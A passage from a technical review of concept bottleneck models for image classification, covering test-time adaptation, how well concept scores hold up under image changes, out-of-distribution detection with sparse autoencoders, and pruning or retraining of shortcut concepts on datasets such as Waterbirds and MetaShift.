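| "Webbed feet" scores 0.7 after a change to C | 1 | 29 | −3.4 |

Turning the "webbed feet" direction so that the photograph scores 0.7 lowers the loss, as intended. But if the pseudo-label is "landbird", the ratio is inverted, and the same procedure pushes the score towards 0.2.

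Next, CONDA **refits the class weights**. It keeps C fixed and trains W and b to predict the pseudo-labels, with an elastic-net penalty at α = 0.99 to keep the weights sparse.

**Residual concepts** are new directions that CONDA adds in case the original list was incomplete. Choi and colleagues usually add five, because accuracy stopped improving beyond that number. The class scores become

W C φ(x) + b + W′ C′ φ(x) + b′

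where C′ holds the new directions and W′ their class weights. CONDA trains both on the pseudo-labels. A penalty discourages new concepts that resemble the old ones or each other, and a reward favours directions that point closely towards the images scoring highest on them. The training objective puts no sparsity penalty on W′, so every class may use all five new concepts, which would raise the NEC by 5.

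### Gains and losses

The table shows accuracy on the target data before and after adaptation, next to the better of the two black boxes.

| Target data | Better black box (%) | Post-hoc CBM (%) | Learned concepts (%) | Label-free CBM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 84.1 (linear probe) | 82.6 → 84.4 | 89.8 → 85.1 | 81.2 → 84.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 55.3 (linear probe) | 51.5 → 53.9 | 72.3 → 70.8 | 52.2 → 54.8 |
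| Waterbirds | 61.1 (zero-shot) | 32.0 → 60.7 | 45.0 → 61.1 | 46.2 → 62.7 |
| MetaShift | 94.7 (zero-shot) | 84.5 → 93.7 | 90.5 → 93.8 | 83.7 → 93.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.7 (linear probe) | 89.7 → 91.2 | 95.0 → 92.5 | 91.8 → 93.2 |

Accuracy rose in 12 of the 15 cases. The largest gain was almost 29 points, for the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds. Even after that gain, the adapted model classified only 60.7% of the birds correctly, where guessing gives 50%, and 43.0% in the class it did worse on.

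In all 12 cases where adaptation helped, the unadapted CBM was less accurate than the better black box. In the three cases where adaptation did harm, the unadapted CBM was more accurate than both black boxes. Choi and colleagues also attribute the losses to pseudo-labels from classifiers worse than the CBM they were supposed to improve.

They also report a more serious failure, on MetaShift images with strong random noise. The zero-shot classifier got 70.5% right and the linear probe 83.5%. The post-hoc CBM reached 89.0% without adaptation, oddly higher than on the clean images. Refitting its weights lowered this to 71.3%, and aligning its concept scores lowered it to 62.0%. A user with no labels for the new data would have no direct way to know that adaptation had made the model worse.

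### Which step helps which shift

Choi and colleagues also applied the steps separately. Under low-level shifts, aligning the concept scores helped most, and alignment alone did better than all three steps together. The same was true on Camelyon17. Under concept-level shifts, alignment made little difference. Refitting the class weights was about as good as the full method, or better. (The text and the caption of the chart with these results name different CBMs, so it is unclear which model they describe.)

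This fits the theory that each failure needs its own repair. Blur changes the score for "webbed feet" although the feet are the same, so restoring the old scores is the right correction. But when backgrounds are reversed, a waterbird on land should score low on "water". To give it the score that waterbirds had in the source data, alignment must turn the "water" direction towards something else. On Waterbirds, when Choi and colleagues used alignment alone and let the directions move freely, accuracy on the worst class fell almost to zero. Holding the directions nearly fixed kept accuracy at its already low level from before adaptation.

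*What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for adaptation methods without a concept layer. Methods that adjust CLIP's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal values, performed much better on corrupted images than on natural shifts and fine-grained classes.

The residual concepts added little accuracy. They raised it from 94.0% to 94.6% on MetaShift, or about three images out of 541, and from 81.9% to 82.3% on three kinds of noise in CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy on the worst class rose more, by just under 2 points in both tests.

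### How much of the recovery belongs to the black boxes

After adaptation, 14 of the 15 CBMs were within 2.5 points of the better black box. The exception, the model with learned concepts on CIFAR-100-C, stayed well above it. On Waterbirds, the three CBMs began 14 points apart and ended within 2, all close to the zero-shot classifier's 61.1%, as would be expected if they had mainly learned to imitate the pseudo-labels. Imitation is easy because each CBM trains on the black boxes' predictions for a batch just before it predicts the classes of the same images.

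The residual concepts could in principle copy a black box completely. With two classes, as in Waterbirds, MetaShift and Camelyon17, a linear probe depends on a single direction in the embedding, so one residual concept that can take any direction could be enough. The penalties on these concepts make an exact copy unlikely. Since these residual concepts added so little accuracy, the CBM probably imitated the black box mostly through its class weights.

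Choi and colleagues got better results with better pseudo-labels, which they produced by adding a vote among similar images to the linear probe. The adapted post-hoc CBM improved from 84.4% to 90.1% on CIFAR-10-C, but only from 60.7% to 62.8% on Waterbirds. Voting helps little there, presumably because the images most similar to a waterbird on land include many landbirds on land.

They also replaced the pseudo-labels with the true labels, as an upper limit on what adaptation could achieve. The post-hoc CBM then reached 95.4% on Waterbirds and 100% on MetaShift. These figures overstate what the concepts can do, because the model had trained on the labels of the test images. On CIFAR-100-C it reached 97.3%, compared with 66.0% on clean source images before adaptation. A bottleneck cannot plausibly work that much better on corrupted images than on clean ones, so much of this accuracy must come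 from having seen the labels.

The adapted CBMs may still be useful, because they are about as accurate as a black box and a person can inspect them. But someone who wanted only accuracy on the reversed Waterbirds could use the zero-shot classifier directly, since it is the source of what little protection there is against the shift.

### Whether the adapted model is still readable

Alignment changes the direction that represents a concept but keeps the concept's label, which may no longer fit. He (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, argues that adapting a CBM has to keep its concept predictions faithful, and proposes masking or amplifying existing concepts instead. Xu and colleagues align concepts between source and target but allow them to differ somewhat. They compare their method with others, including CONDA.

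The refitted weights are easier to check, and on Waterbirds they show what the adaptation changed. Concepts related to land had counted towards "landbird", but after the adaptation they began to count towards "waterbird". Choi and colleagues present this as a success, comparable to a person correcting the model, because it reflects the new link between birds and backgrounds. But the classifier has only begun to replace one shortcut with its opposite. If the birds returned to their usual surroundings, the new weights would count against the right answer. A person reading the original weights would more likely have removed the land concepts than reversed their effect.

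The result on MetaShift was less harmful. Concepts related to beds lost influence, and concepts related to shelves began to count towards both "cat" and "dog". A concept that adds the same amount to both class scores does not affect the decision.

To name the residual concepts, Choi and colleagues compared each one's scores on the target images with CLIP's scores for a list of phrases. On Waterbirds, they named three of the five residual concepts "feathers", "wings" and "beak". They take this as a sign that the method found the bird features missing from the original list.

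These names are doubtful for two reasons. Landbirds and waterbirds all have feathers, wings and a beak, so the presence of these features cannot separate the two classes. If the new concepts help to tell the classes apart, they must encode something more specific than their names describe, which is leakage. The choice of names was also narrow, because the phrases came from ConceptNet entries for "bird", "water" and "land", along with the names of the existing concepts.

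The test for accepting a name is also lenient. It requires a cosine similarity above 0.8 between the concept's scores and CLIP's scores for the phrase, calculated without subtracting each set's mean. Suppose a concept scores 1 on half the images and 3 on the other half, and CLIP gives some phrase the same positive score on every image. CLIP's scores then contain no information about which images the concept scores high on, but the similarity is 0.89 and the name passes.

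Choi and colleagues use this similarity to measure how readable the new concepts are, and recommend watching it while adding them. In their test on Waterbirds, the similarity was highest with four residual concepts and accuracy with five.

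## Whether concept scores stay correct when images change

A sparse decision layer can be no more stable than the concept scores it uses. Choi and colleagues' accuracy figures do not directly show whether those scores stay correct on new data, because badly chosen class weights may also cause classification errors. Other researchers have changed images in controlled ways and examined the concept scores themselves.

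### Birds with one feature replaced

As with the crow's black wings, a network trained on CUB's species labels can get "blue crown" right just by recognising a blue jay. A picture of a blue jay with a yellow crown would reveal this, because such a network would still predict "blue crown".

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. They cover 33 CUB species and 32 replacement attributes, with 50 pictures for each of 768 pairings. Given an ordinary prompt, the image generator often drew a normal blue jay whatever the prompt said about its crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of a bird that the generator could easily draw with that crown. The generator removes noise step by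 step, and at each step the method averages the noise predictions for the two pictures wherever they are similar, which carries the yellow crown over to the blue jay. The method links the pictures less closely as they take shape, and discards the second one at the end.

To build SUB, researchers generated 500 pictures per pairing, checked the new attribute with a model that answers questions about images, and kept the 50 pictures it was most confident about. People then checked 40 pictures for each attribute, and the researchers dropped attributes that looked right in less than 90% of them. The remaining labels are much more accurate than CUB's. For the 17 attributes that SUB shares with the usual 112 CUB concepts, people judged 98.9% of the SUB labels correct. When CUB's species label lists one of these attributes as present, the label for the individual photograph agrees only 57.5% of the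 time.

The table shows how several CBMs did on the 17 shared attributes.

| Model | New attribute marked present (%) | Old attribute marked absent (%) | Accuracy on CUB photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent training | 40.8 | 51.6 | 95.9 |
| CBM, joint training | 34.3 | 54.0 | 96.1 |
| CBM, independent, labels for each photograph | 32.8 | 73.6 | 81.6 |
| One network per concept | 0.4 | 100.0 | 78.3 |
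| Concept embedding model | 45.7 | 87.2 | 77.9 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | |

The two ordinary CBMs were about 96% accurate on real photographs, but they missed the new attribute in most of the synthetic images and still predicted the old one in almost half. One CBM predicted exactly the same concepts for a blue jay with a yellow crown as for a normal blue jay.

Bader and colleagues note that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. That baseline is too high for models that mark few concepts as present. A model that ignores the image and marks a share p of all attributes as present would score p in the first column and 1 − p in the second, so the two scores would sum to about 100%. The sum is 92.4% for the independently trained CBM and 88.3% for the jointly trained one, which means they marked the old attribute as present more often than the new one. The concept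 embedding model's sum is 132.9%, so its scores respond to the replaced feature, though far less than people's answers, which sum to 190.8%. The networks trained one per concept almost never marked either attribute as present.

Using labels for each photograph instead of species labels brought the sum to 106.4%. The CBM predicted the old attribute less often, but it did not detect the new one any better. Better labels alone did not fix the problem, at least with labels as noisy as CUB's.

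Some of the drop may come from the switch to synthetic pictures, because the last column is for real photographs of unaltered birds. Bader and colleagues chose species that a separate classifier recognised in each of 20 unedited synthetic pictures, but a recognisable species doesn't guarantee correct concept scores. Poor image quality should also cause errors in all directions, so it wouldn't easily explain why the ordinary CBMs favoured the old attribute over the one in the picture.

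Vision-language models did somewhat better. Bader and colleagues had CLIP and similar models choose the best match from a group of attributes, such as all the crown colours, plus a "none" option. The models picked the new attribute 39% to 47% of the time, compared with 9% for guessing and 92% for people. They picked the old attribute 18% to 27% of the time, two to three times as often as guessing. CBMs that take their concept scores from CLIP are therefore likely to have a milder form of the same fault. Those scores have low precision on CUB even without a shift.

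### Predicting a tail from the rest of the bird

SUB shows that concept scores can depend on the species. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) tested which part of the image the scores depend on. For example, pixels outside the tail should not affect the score for "white tail".

They blacked out one part of the bird at a time and measured how much each concept score changed, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scores depend on the right regions, covering the tail should change the scores for tail concepts much more than covering the head does. They did the same with COCO, a set of everyday scenes with objects such as bowls and spoons as concepts, and with simple pictures of triangles and squares.

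| Data | Model | Change when the concept's own region is covered | Change when another region is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| CUB | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |

On CUB, the choice of which part to cover made almost no difference. Small changes in the first numerical column are to be expected, because most concepts are absent from any one picture and stay absent when their region is covered. But Raman and colleagues also looked at just the tail concepts that the CBM had scored with high confidence, and even large black patches over the tail rarely changed those scores much. The network was evidently predicting the tail's colour from the chest or head.

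Raman and colleagues suggest that CUB may encourage this, since it labels a bird's tail colour even when the tail is hidden. The inference is useful for ordinary birds but fails for birds with unusual combinations of features, such as those in SUB.

They also prove that correlated concepts make such inference possible. Suppose a concept has s clues among the other concepts. Each clue predicts it with an error of at most α and appears in at least a share β of the images. Then some predictor that never uses the concept's own region has an error of at most

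α + (1 − β)ˢ

With ten clues that are each wrong 5% of the time and appear in 30% of images, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 8%. The second term is the chance that no clue appears, and it is correct only if the clues occur independently. If all ten always appeared together, that chance would be 70% instead of 3%. Still, a network can have high concept accuracy on correlated data without detecting the concept at all.

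More varied training data should make these clues less reliable and force the network to use the right region. To test this, Raman and colleagues trained on between 25% and 100% of the concept combinations in each dataset. They then compared test images with the same value for a concept and recorded the largest difference between their scores for it. The difference fell as the number of combinations grew. With half the combinations, it was 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for both CUB and COCO. Training on more combinations also meant training on more images, so some of the improvement may come from the extra data.

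This result supports the argument of Koh and colleagues for concepts that many classes share, but it also shows the limits of their bird labels. CUB has one list of concepts for each of its 200 species, so it contains at most 200 combinations of its 112 concepts.

Concept scores can depend on unrelated parts of an image even when the concepts are uncorrelated. In the pictures of triangles and squares, the shape in each position is independent of the others, and every network learned the concepts perfectly. Raman and colleagues could still change a concept's score by at least 0.4 on average by altering pixels outside its region, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. These were worst-case alterations, so they give little evidence of how often ordinary changes would cause errors.

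The paper recommends concept embedding models and a related probabilistic design, partly because their scores changed less in these tests. The table gives little support for this recommendation. On the shapes, the ordinary CBM was much better at distinguishing the right region from the wrong one. On CUB, the concept embedding model's scores barely changed whichever part of the bird was covered, so they did not depend on the right part.

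### A standard classifier and a CBM on the same generated images

Neither test compares a CBM with a black box, which has no concept scores. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with a post-hoc CBM built on it by measuring how often each classifier changed its prediction.

Their images came from a generator that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. They inserted a concept layer into the generator, with 15 concepts for CUB birds. For RIVAL-10, which has ten everyday classes such as cars and dogs, they used 18. This gave them two ways to alter a picture:

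- **Continuous changes** add a small amount of noise to the generator's random numbers, so the whole picture changes a little. The size ε is the length of the added noise.
- **Concept flips** switch a chosen number of concepts in the generator from present to absent or the reverse, and then draw the picture again.

The prediction flip rate is the share of altered pictures that a model assigns to a different class from the original. Zhang and colleagues also measured the distance between the CBM's lists of concept scores before and after the change. The table shows the results for birds. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the two flip rates, corrected for nine tests.

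| Change | ResNet-50 flips (%) | CBM flips (%) | Distance between concept scores | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, ε = 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 1.28 | 0.098 |
| Continuous, ε = 0.1 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 1.59 | 0.086 |
| Continuous, ε = 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 3.26 | 0.098 |
| Continuous, ε = 0.5 | 86.3 | 87.8 | 4.08 | 0.098 |
| Continuous, ε = 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 4.84 | 0.098 |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7 | 45.0 | 1.87 | 0.098 |
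| 2 concepts flipped | 58.4 | 60.9 | 2.57 | 0.073 |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7 | 80.1 | 3.61 | 0.032 |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0 | 90.4 | 4.46 | 0.098 |

The CBM changed its prediction more often in all nine rows, but by less than 5 points, and only the difference for five flipped concepts is significant after the correction. Even that result is less certain than it looks, because each p-value comes from five random sets of 200 images that could overlap, so the five measurements are not independent. On RIVAL-10, both classifiers changed less than 1% of their predictions except with ten flipped concepts, where the ResNet-50 changed 6.2% and the CBM 6.1%.

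The number of concepts that change in the picture does not fully explain why the CBM's predictions change. Continuous noise of size 0.3 changed about two of the generator's concepts on average, but it moved the CBM's concept scores further than flipping two concepts did (3.26 compared with 2.57) and changed more of its predictions (76.6% compared with 60.9%). Small changes across the whole picture evidently affected the scores in ways largely unrelated to the named concepts.

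Zhang and colleagues also calculated guarantees with a method called randomized smoothing. It classifies many randomly altered copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no change below a certain size can overturn it. For continuous changes, this size is the certified radius:

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

σ is the strength of the random noise, p₁ and p₂ are the shares of copies assigned to the most common and second most common classes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.1 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.13.

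On the bird images with σ = 0.1, the average radius was 0.103 for the ResNet-50 and 0.092 for the CBM. For concept flips, the radius is the number of flips that cannot change the answer. It averaged less than 0.01 for both classifiers, so almost no bird image was guaranteed to keep its answer after even one flip. On RIVAL-10, the two classifiers had the same radius for continuous changes and nearly the same radius for flips. These guarantees apply to smoothed versions of the classifiers, which training a CBM does not produce by itself.

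RIVAL-10 was too easy to show a difference between the two models, so Zhang and colleagues added ten classes similar to the original ones. With continuous changes of size 0.3, the CBM now had the lower flip rate, at 6.1% compared with 8.0% for the standard network. They conclude that a bottleneck is particularly useful when classes resemble each other. But in their appendix, the order reversed when a DenseNet-161 replaced the ResNet-50, with flip rates of 10.0% for the CBM and 6.7% for the standard network. The CBM was also slightly less stable on CUB, whose species resemble each other too.

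### What a changed prediction means

These flip rates measure sensitivity, which is not always a fault. If five features of a bird change, it may no longer look like the same species, and a good classifier should then change its answer. At the largest continuous change, each classifier changed its answer for more than 92% of the birds, but many of the altered birds may have looked like a different species.

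The generated pictures have no true labels, so Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures on which the two classifiers agreed and treated the shared answer as correct. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, because both classifiers start from the same answer. But both could be wrong about the original picture, in which case a changed prediction might be a correction. The selection also removes pictures that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong, where a bottleneck could matter most.

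Using a generator adds other uncertainties, because flipping "red wing" in its concept layer may also change the background or may hardly change the wing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for real images and for CBMs whose backbone is trained together with the concepts. Their study is good evidence against a large, general advantage for post-hoc CBMs, but much weaker evidence that such CBMs are more fragile than standard networks.

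### Why two earlier studies disagreed

Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about how well CBMs withstand small image changes designed to mislead them. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2023) found that such changes could easily disturb the concept scores. *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness* (Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues, 2024) found CBMs more robust than standard networks, especially CBMs trained sequentially.

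Zhang and colleagues argue that the two studies measured different things. Rasheed and colleagues counted correct class predictions under weak to moderate attacks, while Sinha and colleagues looked at the concepts. Both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose a classifier answers "duck" whenever it detects at least two of webbed feet, a flat bill and a green head. A change that hides the green head from the concept layer makes the explanation wrong but leaves the answer right, so the model would seem robust to someone counting correct classes but not to someone checking its concepts.

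Zhang and colleagues also found that whether the CBM was more robust than the ResNet-50 depended on the type of change. They searched for the most damaging changes within a fixed size limit. When they made continuous changes, the CBM kept its answer for 23.5% of the birds and the ResNet-50 for 8.0%. When they changed the generator's concepts instead, the CBM kept its answer for 41.0% and the ResNet-50 for 44.0%. The pattern was the same under a tighter limit, but the gap for concept changes was wider, with 60.5% for the CBM and 72.0% for the ResNet-50.

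This explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not test it directly, because they used only post-hoc CBMs and Rasheed and colleagues found the clearest advantage with sequential training. Sinha and colleagues' finding matters more to someone who wants to rely on a model's explanation, because a stable class prediction does not help a radiologist decide whether to believe the concept "bone spur".

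### Whether sparse features can flag unfamiliar images

If concept scores can go wrong on new data, it would help to know when an image differs from the training data. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used sparse features to provide such a warning. Their method, SAID, works alongside an ordinary ImageNet classifier and leaves its predictions unchanged, so it is not a CBM. It has these steps:

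1. Train a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers of the frozen classifier.
2. For every class, compute the average feature activations of its training images at each layer.
3. For a new image, compare its activations with the averages for the predicted class, using cosine similarity.
4. Average the similarities over the layers, and flag the image as unfamiliar if the result is below a threshold.

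SAID was tested on eight datasets with content that ImageNet's classes do not cover. With a vision transformer, its average AUC was 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven existing methods. Its lead was smaller with a ResNet-50, at 0.896 against 0.893.

The averages include handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and medical scans, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs. Without those three datasets, SAID's lead over the best existing method falls from 3.0 points to 1.4 with the vision transformer, and SAID is slightly behind with the ResNet-50. On the hardest dataset, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, SAID's AUC was only 0.726 with the transformer and 0.643 with the ResNet-50.

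SAID also had the best average on three datasets of altered ImageNet images, including one with noise and blur. For noise and blur, the clearest signal came from the earlier layers, while in the last layer the damaged images largely overlapped with clean ones. CBMs usually compute their concept scores from the final embedding, where the signs of such damage may already have faded.

Sparsity explains only part of the result. A method that compares images by their raw activations improved more than SAID did when Karmacharya and colleagues gave it the earlier layers, though SAID remained more accurate. SAID's autoencoders for the transformer kept 128 or 384 of their 2,048 features active for each image, too many concepts for a person to read for every image, and performance fell with much smaller numbers.

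The features offer some explanation of a warning. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 name the features and then judge whether the names of the three strongest at each layer fitted an image. The names fitted familiar images more often than altered images or images with new content, and the gap was larger in later layers. The same model wrote and judged the names, so its mistakes could affect both steps.

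An image can trigger a warning that it is unfamiliar even when its predicted class and concept scores are correct. A wrong prediction can also go without a warning, which may be a worse problem when the classifier relies on shortcuts. If a classifier mistakes a waterbird on a lawn for a landbird, SAID compares the picture with the average landbird, which also stands on land. The picture could then look familiar because the classifier relied on the background. Karmacharya and colleagues did not test shifts of this kind.

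## Whether removing or correcting concepts restores accuracy after a shift

A classifier that fails on changed data may still be useful if a person can see why it fails and repair it. The obvious repair for a sparse CBM is to prune the shortcut concept, which means removing it from the classifier for all inputs.

Pruning alone does not repair the waterbird classifier described earlier. Its weights are 1 for webbed feet, 1 for hooked bill and 3 for water background, and its bias is −2.5. The table shows its scores before pruning and after three possible repairs. A positive score means "waterbird".

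| Image | Original | Water pruned | Water pruned, bias refitted to −1 | Water pruned, other weights raised to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +2.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | +2.5 |
| Landbird on water | +0.5 | −2.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Landbird on land | −2.5 | −2.5 | −1 | −2.5 |

If the water weight is removed and nothing else changes, the classifier calls every bird a landbird. It is still right half the time on a test set with birds and backgrounds split evenly. The bird's features can add only 2 to the score, which is not enough to offset the bias of −2.5. That bias suited the classifier when water could add 3.

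Refitting the bias solves the problem but requires labelled images. The method in the last column needs no data. It raises the remaining weights until they add up to 5 again, so the highest possible score stays the same.

### The first pruning experiments

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed this rescaling in 2022 and tested it on ten shifts built from MetaShift. In one, every training picture of a table also showed a dog, but the test pictures of tables did not. The researchers knew about this shortcut in advance, so they set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero.

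Pruning alone raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and pruning with rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Fine-tuning on images from the test distribution raised it to 85.9%, so the combined edit achieved almost half of that gain without any new data. About two thirds of the edit's benefit came from rescaling, as the waterbird example suggests.

They then asked 30 machine learning researchers and practitioners to find the shortcuts themselves. In each of nine scenarios, volunteers saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. They did not know what the shortcut was and got no feedback on accuracy until the end. On average, they removed between three and four concepts per scenario and took 34 seconds.

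| Edit | Accuracy on the affected class (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.0 |
| Random pruning from the same ten concepts | 60.4 |
| Pruning by the volunteers | 71.9 |
| Best pruning, chosen using test data | 74.0 |
| Fine-tuning on test-distribution images | 82.4 |

Each of the 30 volunteers improved the classifiers on average, and 8 improved every classifier. The comparison with random pruning shows that their choices mattered. These figures cover only the class whose pictures had changed, so they do not show whether edits that helped a classifier recognise keyboards made it worse at recognising other classes.

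### A repetition in which pruning rarely helped

Midavaine and colleagues reproduced the MetaShift pruning test in 2024, and Bénard, Arfib and colleagues repeated it in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026). Midavaine and colleagues also found that the post-hoc CBM for CIFAR-10 had about 500 non-zero weights for ten classes, or about 50 per class (an NEC of about 50). Bénard and colleagues limited their models to an NEC of 10, which is closer to what a person would read.

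They compared the usual sparse linear layer with their own non-linear model, the Hoeffding CBM. In the Hoeffding CBM, each concept adds the value of a curve instead of its score times a fixed weight:

class score = b + f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂) + … + fₘ(sₘ)

Here sᵢ is the score of concept i and fᵢ is its curve. A person can still read the model, but has to look at a small graph for each concept instead of a number. The model learns its curves in these steps:

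1. For each class, fit gradient-boosted trees to the concept scores. This method adds up many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it. The result is usually accurate but unreadable.
2. Rewrite the sum of trees as one curve per concept, using a decomposition that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. Its conditions allow only one solution. In theory, a concept gets a flat curve if it adds no information about the class beyond what the other concepts provide.
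3. Keep the curves that vary most across the training images, up to the chosen NEC.
4. Refit the trees and curves with only these concepts. If a curve mostly rose or mostly fell in the first fit, force it to do so everywhere.

Bénard and colleagues argue that using straight lines to relate concept scores to class scores leads a classifier to select irrelevant concepts. In their simulated example, with bird names added here, the right score for "waterbird" depends only on s, the concept score for "webbed feet". The right score is 0 when s is below 0.5 and 10(s − 0.5) above that. A second concept, "dry ground", scores 1 − 2s when s is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

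The score is flat and then rises, so no straight line in s fits it, but the sum 10 × webbed feet + 5 × dry ground − 5 fits it exactly. At s = 0.2, dry ground scores 0.6 and the sum is 2 + 3 − 5 = 0, which is the correct score. A linear classifier therefore fits better when it counts dry ground as evidence for a waterbird. In the simulation, which included some noise, a linear model explained 80% of the variation with the relevant concept alone and 94% with both concepts. The Hoeffding method explained 99% and gave the irrelevant concept an almost flat curve.

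The same difference appeared when they added artificial concepts, made from noisy copies of real concept scores, to the concept lists for several image datasets. On ImageNet at an NEC of 5, the artificial concepts made up 72% of the concepts that the linear layer selected and 3.8% of those that the Hoeffding CBM selected.

For the pruning test, Bénard and colleagues trained both models on five classes, one of which had a shortcut. They then set the shortcut concept's contribution to zero without retraining. The table gives the results for one shift, in which training pictures of beds mostly contained cats and test pictures contained dogs.

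| | Linear CBM, before → after pruning | Hoeffding CBM, before → after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on beds | 0.78 → 0.00 | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Average over the five classes | 0.906 → 0.764 | 0.912 → 0.912 |
| Average over six shifts | 0.850 → 0.781 | 0.848 → 0.831 |

Pruning clearly hurt the Hoeffding CBM less, but neither model benefited from it. Across six shifts and two models, pruning lowered accuracy nine times, left it unchanged twice, and raised it once, by 0.4 points. These results may differ from the 2022 results because both models were already about 85% accurate on the shifted data, which left less to repair. Another possible reason is that Bénard and colleagues did not rescale the remaining weights.

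They conclude that the linear model recognised beds entirely by the shortcut. This explanation is incomplete, because the test pictures had no cats and the linear model still recognised 78% of the beds before pruning. The "cat" concept may also respond to dogs. Calibration could also explain part of the drop to zero. The Hoeffding CBM receives concept scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the linear model did too, "cat" would have added something to the bed score of nearly every picture. Removing it would then lower every bed score, much as pruning water made the waterbird classifier call every bird a landbird. Refitting the bias after pruning would have helped to separate these explanations.

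Bénard and colleagues retrained both models on Waterbirds, where the training data contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. They either removed the background concepts and left the rest unchanged, or retrained the model using only the bird concepts it had selected.

| Model | Change | Landbirds on land (%) | Landbirds on water (%) | Waterbirds on water (%) | Waterbirds on land (%) |
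|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding CBM | none | 99.6 | 58.0 | 89.3 | 34.9 |
| Hoeffding CBM | background removed | 100.0 | 97.7 | 36.1 | 11.7 |
| Hoeffding CBM | retrained on bird concepts | 98.9 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 41.3 |
| Linear CBM | none | 99.7 | 61.2 | 88.3 | 22.1 |
| Linear CBM | retrained on bird concepts | 99.6 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 35.2 |

In the second row, a real model fails as in the waterbird example. The Hoeffding CBM calls most birds landbirds without its background concepts. The table omits the linear model with background removed because its published figures don't match the description in the text. After retraining, the two models were within about a point of each other on average, so the non-linear curves matter much less when retraining is possible.

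Both retrained models still got most waterbirds on land wrong, even though every concept they used described a bird. Choosing concepts with the right names was evidently not enough to restore accuracy on these images.

### Turning feedback on concepts into retraining

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, use people's judgement of the concepts to change the training data as well as the classifier. Their method, CBDebug, starts when a person marks some concepts as irrelevant to the task, such as "beach" and "forest" for classifying birds. It removes these concepts from the classifier but still uses their scores to find out which training images fit the shortcut. It then works as follows:

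1. **Label.** Record how strongly every training image scores on each of the marked concepts.
2. **Reweight.** Give more weight to images in which the marked concepts and the class do not go together in the usual way, such as a waterbird in a forest.
3. **Augment.** Alter the images that received low weights by mixing in a picture of a marked concept while keeping the class label. A waterbird on water may get a faint overlay of bamboo, for example.
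4. **Retrain** on the altered and reweighted images.

The weights come from a comparison with shuffled data. Enouen and Galhotra make a copy of the dataset in which they randomly reassign the class labels, so the marked concepts no longer predict the class. They then train a small classifier to tell shuffled examples from real ones. If it gives an example a probability η of being shuffled, the weight is

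u = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird in a forest is rare in the real data but common in the shuffled data. If η is 0.9, its weight is 9.

If the marked concepts measured the background perfectly, the ideal weights could be calculated from image counts. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 1,113 show waterbirds and 3,554 have land backgrounds. If bird and background were independent, there would be 1,113 × 3,554 / 4,795 = 825 images of waterbirds on land. There are 56, so each should get a weight of 825 / 56 = 14.7. The table compares the ideal weights with the average weights produced by one user's feedback.

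| Training images | Number | Ideal weight | Actual average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The actual weights shift the balance in the right direction, but for the two rare groups they are only about half as large as they should be, presumably because the concept scores measure the background imperfectly. They still raise the share of waterbird training weight given to birds on land from 5% to almost 40%. This step depends on having the 56 training images of waterbirds on land to give more weight to. The versions of the dataset used by Choi and colleagues and by Bénard and colleagues have no such images.

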